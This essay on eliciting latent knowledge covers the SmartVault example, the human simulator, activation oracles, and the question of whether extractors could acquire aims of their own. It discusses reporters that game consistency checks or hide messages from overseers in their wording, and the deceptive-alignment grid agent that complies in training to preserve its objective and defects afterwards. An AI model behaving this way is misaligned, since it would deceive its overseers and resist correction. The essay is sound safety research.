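# Does a tool that extracts an AI model's hidden knowledge itself need to be aligned?

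## What does a latent-knowledge extractor do, and how can it go wrong?

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of extracting information from a trained AI model that the model uses internally but does not state in its output. Most proposals add a second component, an extractor, which takes the internal state of the first model (the target model) as input and produces an answer people can read. An extractor can be anything from a small statistical classifier to a full language model. Many extractors are themselves trained with machine learning, which raises the question of whether they need the same scrutiny as the models they examine.

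*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a small example of latent knowledge. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to name attributes of a text, such as the writer's native language. The texts included English essays by writers with nine different native languages. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better when given written descriptions of its own activations (the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input) than when given the text. Its activations apparently held more information about the writer than its direct answers showed.

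### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond, and an AI system runs its sensors and actuators to keep thieves out. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage would get the best rating.

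Most of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the camera footage. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it on its pedestal will rate as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough planner might defeat every camera, and partly because they think something has already gone wrong if the owners must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

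To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must represent, somewhere in its computation, the tampering that produces the picture. The owners lack this information, so the proposal is to attach a reporter to that computation and ask the reporter whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter answers "no", the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering would have worked.

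### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so its plans are simple and people can spot any tampering. People answer questions about what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. Christiano and colleagues find it at first glance plausible that such a reporter would also answer harder questions truthfully, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words. But at least two very different reporters would pass this training.

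One is the direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents as true. The predictor might keep a variable for what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's variables and converts them into the human category. When ARC announced the work, it named this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

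The other is the human simulator. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers with that conclusion. Researchers still use the pair to explain the problem, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

The table follows both reporters through four cases, with the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Case | In training? | What the predictor represents | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
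|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Diamond present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | Diamond gone | No | No | No |
| A thief holds a photograph to the lens, with its edges showing | Yes | Diamond gone, image false | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a flawless false image | No | Diamond gone, image false | Yes | **No** | **Yes** |

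Both reporters get three out of three in training, and more cases of the same kind would not distinguish them. Let *h*(*x*) be the human's answer in case *x* and *t*(*x*) the answer that follows from what the predictor represents. Training minimises the mismatch between the reporter's answers and *h*(*x*), summed over the training cases. The human simulator always outputs *h*(*x*), so its mismatch is zero on any training set. The direct translator outputs *t*(*x*), so its mismatch is zero as long as *t*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) in every training case. Restricting training to easy cases ensures this. If the human labels even one case wrongly, the simulator copies the mistake and has a lower mismatch than the translator. Adding the fourth row to the training set would not help, because the people labelling it would write "yes".

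Better-informed labels penalise some bad reporters but not all of them. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the watchers miss, so they see nothing wrong. The operator's label, "no", penalises a reporter that imitates the watchers, but not one that imitates an ideally thorough watcher who checks all hundred flaws. That second reporter will still fail when a plan exploits a physical effect that no human knows about. Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that extend what people understand, and find the same difficulty with plans that are beyond even that extended understanding.

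This argument shows that the training score does not determine which of the two training produces, but not that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which one gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights) would find. They deliberately set a harsh standard, rejecting a training method for a single conceivable failure, because they fear that a method good enough for human-level systems could break down soon afterwards. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting this standard is possible. Someone content with a method that usually works could find the same table much less alarming.

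In a small experiment reported in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave language models a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Jayabahu then trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from activations, to recover the true bit. In ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game prescribes, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either. Jayabahu therefore tested the probes on rival trials, where the two differ, using a score (AUROC) where 1 means the probe ranks the trials perfectly, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. On a version of the model Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006, as expected if it were reading the prescribed answer. Probes trained on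 both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be recovered from them.

Those better probes had about twice as many examples, and they had correct labels for the rival trials, which the vault's owners cannot get. The bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. The result most relevant to the two reporters comes from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which Jayabahu instructed to deceive rivals. Two probes that each got every held-out ally trial right scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, so perfect results on the checkable cases barely helped predict results on the others.

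### Extractors in use today

The reporter of 2021 was a thought experiment, but researchers now build real extractors, which vary widely in size and complexity. The simplest is the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare using one to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by training a copy of the target model to accept activations as part of its prompt. A user can then ask the oracle in ordinary English what secret word the target model is hiding.

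A natural language autoencoder works without being asked questions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a version in which a verbaliser turns an activation into a passage of text and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation match the original.

An auditing agent is a language model that uses a set of tools to investigate a target model over many steps. Those tools may include other extractors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes a benchmark in which such agents examine a model that researchers deliberately misaligned.

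A linear probe is a single list of weights. An oracle is as large and capable as the model it reads, and an auditing agent also chooses what to examine next. Only some of the failures below can therefore occur in a probe, and the rest apply only to the larger systems.

### Four ways to fail

If an extractor reports that the diamond is safe when the predictor represents it as gone, the extractor may simply have made a mistake. Anthropic found that its autoencoders sometimes invent details. In one case, an autoencoder attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. A fluent claim that neither the activation nor the input supports is a confabulation. Users may not notice it, because an oracle answers in a plain sentence that doesn't show how certain the oracle is. This problem motivates *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). An unsupported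 answer can even be true. According to results reviewed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), extractors that put activations into words often report what they themselves learned in training rather than what the target model learned.

An extractor may instead have learned to leave something out, or to echo what people already believe. The human simulator is a pure case of echoing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports an experimental case of omission. After training on activations in which a hidden word was always present, its oracles became worse at naming that word, although probes could still find it inside the oracle. Neither kind of failure requires a motive, because the extractor is answering in the way training rewarded. Unlike ordinary errors, these mistakes are systematic, and the human simulator makes them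 exactly where nobody can catch them.

A report's wording can also carry a private code, meaning information that another model can use but a human reader cannot see. Autoencoder training allows this because the score measures only how well the reconstructor recovers the activation, not whether a person understands the text. A verbaliser could in principle use the choice between two synonyms to signal that the diamond was stolen. The reconstructor would learn the convention and the score would be excellent, but a person reading the text would learn nothing about the diamond.

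Finally, the extractor might pursue an objective of its own and misreport to advance it. Such an extractor could answer every checkable question correctly because failing a check would hinder that objective. Of the four failures, only this one would naturally be called deception. Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that training the predictor may produce a component that searches for ways to reach a goal.

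The wrong answer about the diamond looks the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Better training data and a measure of confidence should reduce plain error. More labels of the same kind do not help against a human simulator, as the table shows. One would have to examine the wording of answers, as well as their truth, to counter a private code. An extractor with its own objective may adapt to whatever test it expects.

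### Two senses of "aligned"

An extractor can be aligned in a weak or a strong sense. It is weakly aligned if its answers are true even where nobody can check them. It is strongly aligned if it has no aims that conflict with those of the people it reports to.

In the weak sense, "true" means true as far as the target model knows. Christiano and colleagues set the goal that the system should never give an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. If a thief fools the predictor itself, a direct translator will wrongly report that the diamond is safe, but it will not have failed as an extractor.

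A human simulator may have no aims, in which case it trivially satisfies the strong sense of alignment while failing the weak one in the cases that matter most. The same is true of Jayabahu's reversed probe, which is a list of weights and has no aims. It also seems that an extractor with conflicting aims could give true answers for a long time if lying never gained it anything, though nobody should count on that continuing. So evidence that an extractor has no aims is not evidence that it tells the truth, and a record of true answers on checkable questions doesn't settle whether it has aims or whether it tells the truth on other questions.

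Alignment in the weak sense also requires much less than people usually mean by aligning an AI system. Christiano and colleagues call their problem "much narrower" than alignment because it leaves aside the complexity of human values and the incentives of powerful optimisers. They also limit it to questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. For example, a reporter can report whether the diamond is in the room without modelling what a good future would look like.

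### What counts as knowing

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what the target model knows, but one can object that a model represents many things it does not believe. A predictor that guards a vault benefits from representing what the thief expects and what the guard will conclude from the monitor. An extractor might report one of those representations as the model's own belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that carrying information is not enough for belief, and that even in minds that have beliefs, some representations are not beliefs.

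Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and survives rephrasing, so that a model that believes Paris is in France also disbelieves that Paris is not in France.
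- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Relying on accuracy alone has already misled researchers. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had reached over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts, and found that it fell to 40–60% once they added negated sentences. Adding negations is easy, but another problem is harder to fix. Researchers can train and test a truth probe only on settled claims, and the true ones are also the ones that scientists accept or that are easy to verify online. A probe could therefore pass these tests by detecting scientific consensus instead of truth, which would make it similar to the human simulator.

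Researchers can learn more from whether a model uses a supposed representation of truth, because they can test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the model's answers change accordingly. Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar idea. They don't define knowledge, but they count it as strong evidence that a model knows a fact if some feature of its computation tracks the fact and the model does better at its task because of that. They say a definition can wait because every extraction method proposed so far fails even in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knows.

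This reply seems good enough for the diamond, but it is weaker for many of the questions that researchers now put to extractors. The SmartVault questions concern an object in a room, and Christiano and colleagues chose them partly because they do not ask what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), by contrast, asks an oracle whether a model "believes" that it is in evaluation or in deployment, and measures how strongly the oracle favours one word over the other. Truth probes raise the same doubt because they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges. Jayabahu claims only that the secret bit is decodable, not that the model believes or uses it. Researchers cannot check a model's beliefs directly, as they could check whether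 a diamond is in a room, so a convincing test of an extractor requires either an answer that they planted themselves or an intervention showing that the model acts on what the extractor reads.

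## Why does extracting knowledge lead back to the same problem?

Planting an answer in a model tests an extractor only on that answer. For other answers, the people who use the extractor have to trust it, and many of the reasons for distrusting the target model seem to apply to the extractor too. Discussions of this difficulty often conflate two regresses. The upward regress concerns trust, and goes from the predictor to its reporter and then to whatever checks the reporter. The downward regress goes from the predictor to smaller models that may form inside it and hold knowledge of their own. It would remain even if everyone trusted the reporter, because an honest reporter could still fail to access what an inner model represents.

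### A reporter for the reporter

Suppose developers fear that a predictor is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training only to serve a different objective later. They attach a reporter and ask it whether the predictor is hiding anything. But the reporter is also a trained model, and if training could produce a deceptive predictor, similar training could produce a deceptive reporter. A reassuring answer would then be very weak evidence that the predictor is hiding nothing.

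Critics call the proposal circular for this reason. Anyone who assumes a reliable reporter has already assumed that people can train at least one kind of model and be sure it isn't deceptive. The critics grant that this is in one sense easier, since it concerns a single type of model, but they expect it to require the same insights. Developers cannot trust the reporter unless they have a method for training honest reporters, and if they have one, they could use it on the predictor and skip the reporter.

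If deception appeared in predictors before it appeared in reporters, people could rely on reporters for a while, but eventually the reporters would need reporters of their own. This would create a stack with the predictor *R*₀ at the bottom, its reporter *R*₁ above it, and so on up to *R*ₙ. What *R*₁ reports about *R*₀ is good evidence only if *R*₁ is honest. The evidence for that comes from *R*₂, and so on up to *R*ₙ, which nothing examines. The stack therefore moves the assumption of honesty from *R*₀ to *R*ₙ. This is progress if *R*ₙ is much easier to trust than *R*₀, perhaps because people can inspect all of it by hand, but not if *R*ₙ came out of the same training as everything below it.

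Even a stack with a trustworthy top would give developers only a test for deception. They would still not know how to train a predictor that passes it honestly. If *R*₁ correctly flags the predictor, the developers can discard it and train another, but they can't learn from the flag what to change. Using the flag as a training penalty would reward every predictor that *R*₁ fails to flag, including one whose deception it cannot detect. The test would still be worth having, since it could stop a dangerous release.

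Reporters can also form a sequence without higher-level reporters inspecting lower-level ones. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), from a contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, lists "Train a sequence of reporters" as one family of entries, with submissions from Derek Shiller, from Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and from Oam Patel. People might start with a weak predictor whose reporter they can check themselves. That reporter would then help them train the next one, which reads a slightly stronger predictor.

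Christiano and colleagues use similar reasoning when they discuss AI assistants that help people judge difficult cases. They treat alignment as an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every later step preserves. Trust then starts with the weakest systems, whose answers people can check, so it doesn't depend on a final overseer that nobody has checked. The argument assumes that no step loses the property, because one bad step could spoil all the later ones. They offer this as a hope and do not work out the details. How well chains of AI overseers work in practice is an empirical question.

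### A predictor that learns while it predicts

The downward regress does not require deception. Christiano and colleagues discuss it in an appendix on learned optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach some objective. They mean only searches that raise the extraction problem again, presumably because these involve learning new models that may be opaque. Without that restriction, the description would cover every predictor in their report, since finding the best explanation for some camera footage is already a kind of search.

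Ordinary reasoning does not qualify. If a predictor makes logical deductions, they expect a direct translator to be able to learn what its internal statements mean and put them into human terms, much as it does with the diamond's coordinates. They expect the same even if the predictor uses heuristics to choose its next deductions, but they describe such claims as rough guesses that would need checking after simpler cases are solved.

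A problem arises when the predictor learns during a prediction. Once it has identified the kinds of objects in a scene, it may train a specialized model to simulate their interactions faster. For example, if the thief in the vault uses an unfamiliar robot arm, the predictor might fit a small model of the arm to the opening seconds of footage. Only that small model would represent the diamond as being in the gripper.

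An ordinary direct translator would miss this because it relies on the predictor's variables keeping the same meaning across inputs, so that training can find one translation and reuse it. But the predictor builds a new inner model *w* for each input, and the reporter needs a translation *T*(*w*) that suits that particular *w*. The reporter therefore needs a procedure for finding *T*(*w*) for each new *w*, which amounts to solving a small version of the extraction problem for every input.

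Christiano and colleagues do not think the main worry is how much computation this takes, though it sounds like a lot. The predictor is already solving a learning problem for every input. If extraction adds little to the computation needed to train a predictor in general, it should add little here too.

They worry about which procedure the reporter would learn. They would like it to apply whatever careful method researchers had used outside the model to get an honest inner reporter. It might instead become what they call a meta-human-simulator, which would use plain gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a human would, and then pass those answers on. This would repeat, inside the model, the naive training that could not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator in the SmartVault.

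The two procedures again get the same training score, and the naive one is easier to carry out. If the careful method also needs human effort, the reporter cannot have people do that work for each prediction. It would have to learn the relevant facts about people and use a version of the method that runs on those facts.

So a method that guaranteed an honest translation of the predictor's own variables would not be enough. Researchers would also have to find a way to encourage the reporter to apply an equally good method inside, and it is hard to say how to do that before anyone knows what the method is.

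### A predictor that plans its own computation

A predictor may also contain an inner model that it uses for planning. Christiano and colleagues imagine one with a "cognitive scratchspace", which could be as literal as pen and paper or an external calculator. The predictor uses its inner model to choose a sequence of steps to carry out there that should lead to an accurate prediction of the footage. It searches over ways of doing its own calculation, whereas the planner that operates the vault searches over actions in the building.

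Some of the predictor's knowledge will then sit in the inner model, and a reporter would have to extract it from there. But the calculation on the scratchspace may also build up knowledge. If the predictor runs a learning algorithm there, that algorithm can end up representing things that the inner model does not, even though the inner model correctly identified it as a good algorithm to run. Extracting knowledge from the large model has now become two smaller extraction problems, one for each place where knowledge can form. A realistic system could have many such places, with no clear boundaries between them, though the authors see no particular reason to think this makes the problem impossible.

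The descent through inner models has to stop somewhere, because each one must fit within the computation of the model that contains it. The upward regress of reporters has no comparable limit, since each new reporter may be as complicated as the one below it. The limit on inner models offers some reassurance, but a short learning program can produce a large and complicated model, so an inner model can be hard to read even when the program that produced it is simple. Christiano and colleagues also consider a learned optimiser that designs a new AI and runs it on an external computer, where the original model's size no longer limits it. They leave that case to future people and AI systems, and want today's methods to ensure that those AI systems are motivated to deal with it.

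They suspect that the learning predictor and the planning predictor should eventually get the same treatment, but they aren't confident about how to unify them. They plan to solve the extraction problem for one of them, then consider the other, and then move on to the hardest kind of learned optimiser they can think of.

### Three responses

The response they develop furthest is imitative generalisation. It searches for information that would enable a person, usually with AI assistants, to give good answers, whereas ordinary training searches for a network that gives good answers itself. It also penalises information that the person finds improbable. Another model then learns to imitate the informed person, so that nobody has to consult that person about every case. The aim is to combine the power of gradient descent with a human sense of what is plausible.

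For the learning predictor, the useful information would be where the inner learner is and what it is doing. People could then apply their extraction method directly to the inner learner and use the results to label questions they could not answer before. A reporter trained on those labels might learn to do this extraction by itself. This approach may be feasible because a reporter that trains its own inner reporter has to locate the inner learner anyway, so locating it and leaving the rest to people should be easier to learn.

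For the planning predictor, the search would be for the inner model itself, in a form a person can use. Christiano and colleagues hope that this model is simpler than the whole predictor, because specifying the predictor requires specifying the inner model too. If a person with enough assistance could use the inner model as effectively as the predictor did, gradient descent would find that model directly, and people could apply an ordinary extraction method to it.

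Putting knowledge into a form that people can use may take more resources than leaving it in an opaque network, and developers who do it may fall behind those who don't. When Christiano and colleagues list what they would try in practice, they say it is unclear whether they could get imitative generalisation working. Imitative generalisation also does not remove the need for an extraction method, because the model of the world that the search finds may lack familiar concepts such as "diamond". Or the label may remain but mean something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People could inspect the model but would still have to work out what it represents.

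Another response is to ask the model for a certificate, some evidence that its answer is good. Suppose researchers had shown that the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well tends to be honest. If *f* is that function, the fact that it is the fastest is evidence for its answer *f*(*Q*) to a new question *Q*. Normally the researchers would search for *f* themselves. If the predictor itself learns, they could let the model run a similar search inside itself for the fastest inner reporter and supply the evidence from that search. A realistic certificate would probably combine evidence from both searches.

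This could work well with a planning predictor. If the model can score well only by supplying a strong certificate, it may get one by applying the extraction method to its own inner model. The authors call the approach plausible but see "huge questions and uncertainties". The obvious question is whether people could check a certificate without trusting the model that produced it.

Finally, researchers could take no special measures for the inner reporter. Some solutions might be reflective, meaning that a rule imposed on the outer reporter automatically gives the inner reporter the same incentive. One rule that Christiano and colleagues consider rewards a reporter for depending on the most "upstream" part of the predictor, the early computation that works out what is happening, in the hope that an honest answer is available there sooner than a simulation of a human's answer. Perhaps an inner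 reporter would then also depend on the upstream part of the inner model. They don't find this particularly plausible for this rule or any of the others they discuss. One reason is that finding an inner reporter takes far more computation than using it to answer a question, so a rule based on the amount of computation would presumably affect mainly the search and have little effect on which part of the inner model the resulting reporter depends on.

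They are also sceptical about leaving a planning predictor as it is. A sufficiently powerful model can probably tell whether an input could have appeared in its training set. If it reasons about how to get a good training score, its behaviour may become pathological on inputs that could not have appeared there. Those inputs include the cases for which people need an extractor, such as a flawless false image of the diamond, which no one can label correctly.

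### Starting with the simple case

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on predictors without inner learners, which they call the base case. They expect any solution for learned optimisers to build on a solution to it. They have found it very hard to work on the recursive problem without knowing how to solve the base case, but easy to work on the base case without thinking about the recursion. They also think researchers are more likely to find a method for the base case and then discover that it is reflective than the other way round.

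This is a sensible order of work, but the authors say they have very little idea how much difficulty would remain once the base case is solved. Learned optimisers might then be straightforward, or they might contain most of the difficulty. The authors even consider it plausible that their existing ideas come close to solving the base case, and that the remaining counterexamples are really cases of learned optimisation.

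Their practical advice reflects the same uncertainty. If someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train a varied set of reporters, using different data and different penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. They would act on a single report because a reporter that does well in training and fails later has probably started to imitate people, so it will tend to miss tampering rather than report it falsely. This argument fails if training rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms. It also seems to fail for a reporter with its own objective, which might either hide tampering or report it falsely.

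They think this approach could plausibly work for the base case, but they expect such methods would "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that implement learned optimisation. That 2021 prediction rests on argument, not experiments, and it applies only to models that actually contain learned optimisers.

### Does the charge of circularity hold?

The critics' claim that an honest reporter would be redundant does not fit the SmartVault very well. The predictor outputs only footage, which can be perfectly accurate while the diamond is gone. Even a non-deceptive predictor would not answer questions about the diamond, so the owners would still need something to translate what it represents. The claim is much stronger for a chatbot, which answers questions. If its developers could reliably train it to answer honestly, they would have less need for a second model to report on it.

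A method may also be practical for training a reporter but not a predictor. Suppose that training the reporter costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, and that a safe training method doubles the cost of training any model. Using the method on the reporter would add 10% of the predictor's training cost to the project, while using it on the predictor would add 100%. Similarly, requiring a model to represent the world in human concepts could make a predictor less accurate, but a reporter needs those concepts anyway.

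These advantages depend on the reporter being the easier model to train. Christiano and colleagues think the hardest cases are those in which a familiar concept corresponds to something very complicated inside the predictor. They consider the worst of these to be cases where specifying the correspondence takes more information than specifying the predictor. The reporter could then stop being the easier model to train. A reporter could also easily make up the structure that people are looking for.

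A reporter may not be a simpler kind of system than the predictor, and even a plan for building an honest reporter may first produce one that is an optimiser. In one of the schemes that Christiano and colleagues find most promising, researchers would improve the penalties on reporters until a typical bad reporter was a learned optimiser that could translate directly but also used other tricks to get a good score. Christiano and colleagues give this step less than a 50% chance of working. If it did work, researchers would use imitative generalisation to separate the direct translator from the tricks, and keep only the translator.

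The developers could also accept an unreliable training method if they had a reliable way of checking what it produced. They would then train many extractors and discard those that failed the check. The check wouldn't have to cover everything. Christiano and colleagues suggest that getting even a single question answered correctly might help, because researchers could train a general reporter that has to agree with the narrow one they already trust. But agreement on the narrow question does not by itself establish honesty on the others, since researchers have already found probes that agree on one kind of trial and diverge on another.

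The circularity objection is therefore right when developers must train the extractor with the method whose reliability is in doubt and cannot independently check the result. An activation oracle comes fairly close to this case because it starts as a copy of its target. If the target had its own objective, the copy would presumably start with that objective too, and further training on questions with known answers might or might not remove it. A linear probe is much further from this case because it is too simple to contain a plan.

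For extractors between these extremes, the answer depends on whether training gives them goals, whether an extractor much smaller or faster than the target can still read it, and whether people can catch a false report without assuming the extractor is honest.

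## Could an extractor acquire aims of its own?

An extractor can mislead people without having any aims, as a human simulator would. Whether it has aims depends on how it works inside. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. By this definition, two extractors could give identical answers even if only one pursues an objective.

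A learned optimiser can end up with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on, because it only has to do well on the training cases. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would explain its success in training. Similarly, an extractor that learns to match people's answers might end up searching for true answers, or for answers that nobody will dispute.

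The idea that an extractor could acquire aims of its own rests on theoretical argument. Hubinger and colleagues gave no examples because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also warned that a learned optimiser would be hard to recognise, since there is no precise general definition of one and researchers can read only part of what happens inside a network. They foresaw a version of the problem with extractors. Developers might keep bad objectives out of a model by inspecting its internals during training, but the inspecting process might itself need training, "which might result in the same problem at this second layer".

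### When training favours search

Learned optimisers are more likely when the task is varied. Suppose a task comes in *N* versions, each needing its own strategy, and let *P* be the total amount of optimisation that training can do. Training can put all of this into tuning strategies directly. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) of it on building a model that does an amount *x* of optimisation for itself each time it runs. The optimisation that goes into each version is then

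(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The first term is the tuning that training must spread over all *N* versions. The second is the model's own search, which goes entirely into the case at hand. One more unit of search adds 1 to the second term and takes *f*′(*x*)/*N* from the first, so more search raises the total when *N* is larger than *f*′(*x*). Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. A probe that detects one property has an *N* of about 1. An activation oracle that must answer any English question about any activation has a much larger *N*, although many of those questions probably need similar strategies.

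Other conditions also make search more likely. Training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure can be a compact way of producing complicated behaviour: a general method for solving mazes may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. Larger models can hold more complicated algorithms, and a model that can store intermediate results has more room to search. Tasks that involve people may also contribute, because a model that has learned to reason about people's goals might reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. This applies to extractors in particular, because they can do better in training by modelling the people who label their data.

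However, gradient descent improves a model in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may perform no better than none. Training might therefore never produce an optimiser, even if a complete one would score well.

How far these conditions apply depends on the extractor. A linear probe cannot compare alternatives, so no training data could turn it into an optimiser. A small reporter head (a few extra layers attached to the predictor) has slightly more capacity to optimise, but it answers a limited range of questions with a short, fixed computation. If search affected its answers, the predictor would probably have done most of the searching.

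A fine-tuned language model is at far greater risk of acquiring aims of its own. It is large, it answers varied questions, it can use the text it has already written as working memory, and its original training taught it to predict what people write. Training in small steps is also less of an obstacle, because fine-tuning can use any search procedure that the original training built. An auditing agent has all of these features, and its task also requires planning, since it must decide what to test next based on what it has found.

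### How a demand for honesty can produce a searcher

Developers may also push an extractor towards search by trying to make it honest. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters whose answers are inconsistent across many inputs. In their example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Some plans have an innocuous-looking property, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, that happens to help corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and 1% to real protection, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People can see the property but don't know that it matters, and when the diamond looks safe, they consider tampering and real protection equally likely.

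A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of these cases and a safe diamond in 1%. It treats the two as independent, so it reports both in about 0.5%. A human simulator divides the cases that look safe between the two explanations and reports each in 25%. If it treated them as independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases, but it does so in only 0.5%, because a person who has one explanation for the picture doesn't need the other. People could notice and penalise this odd pattern without knowing what happened in any single case.

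A bad reporter could get around the penalty by starting from the human simulator's answers, searching for combinations of properties where those answers would be suspiciously correlated, and adjusting the answers until the pattern disappeared. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a game of looking consistent according to the checks a human can apply. A reporter that plays this game is an optimiser whose objective is to pass the checks, and it will answer honestly only where honesty is the easiest way to pass.

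Cheating might take little computation. The reporter needs to detect where people are wrong to determine which way to adjust its answers, but it could do this using a model only slightly better than theirs. In the authors' illustration, the human model has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*. The reporter could then run the intermediate model many times with less computation than translating from the predictor would take. The authors call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large advantage.

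Penalties on computation time might also select for search, although Hubinger and colleagues expect them to discourage learned optimisers. If the predictor is huge, computing each further part of its picture of the world takes a lot of computation, so a reporter can save time by searching for an argument that settles the question early. Christiano and colleagues describe a bad reporter that gives the answer "the diamond is safe" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or people will believe it is. The two views seem compatible, because a time penalty discourages search that increases total computation but can encourage search that reduces it.

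A reporter that becomes an optimiser this way will mislead people wherever the truth differs from the answer that passes the checks, even if it has learned direct translation as one of its methods. But its objective would concern only its score on the current answers, so it would have no reason to accept a worse score now for a later advantage.

### From searching to deceiving

Deceptive alignment requires three things besides search, according to Hubinger and colleagues. The optimiser must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, or some other way to gain more by waiting. It must also be able to model that training selects it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

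They illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B at once, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, its objective survives and it can reach B in the remaining three runs. An agent with no concern for later runs would go straight to B, as would one that did not know about the training. An agent that expected training to last forever would gain nothing by waiting. For an extractor, going to A would mean answering checkable questions truthfully, and going to B might mean hiding something once nobody could check.

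The table applies the three conditions to the four kinds of extractor. Its entries are inferences from the conditions, since nobody has measured them.

| Extractor | Objective that outlasts an update | Model of its own training | Expectation that training will end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Small reporter head | Ordinary training gives no reason for one | Unlikely, unless it can read one from the predictor | Unlikely |
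| Fine-tuned language model | Could inherit one | Plausible, from text about how people train models | Plausible, from the same text |
| Auditing agent | Could inherit one, or acquire one through long tasks | Plausible, and its tools may reveal more | Plausible, and it may find signs that it is in use |

Knowledge of training is probably the easiest condition for a language model to meet. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had to imagine a stock-forecasting agent that learned about its own situation from data on AI technology. Developers now routinely train language models on text that describes how such models are made. Consistency checks may add to this knowledge, because a reporter that answers so as to look consistent must represent what the checks reward.

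A lasting objective is harder to explain. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would favour one. They think this is most plausible when a task requires one for good performance, for example because actions in one episode permanently affect later episodes. Answering separate questions about activations doesn't require a lasting objective, so an extractor that does only this would probably have to get one from somewhere else.

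### What a copied extractor starts with

An extractor could acquire an aim from the target if it starts as a copy of the target, as an activation oracle does. A copy of a deceptively aligned model may meet all three conditions before its new training starts. Its best strategy in that training would then be to answer every question correctly.

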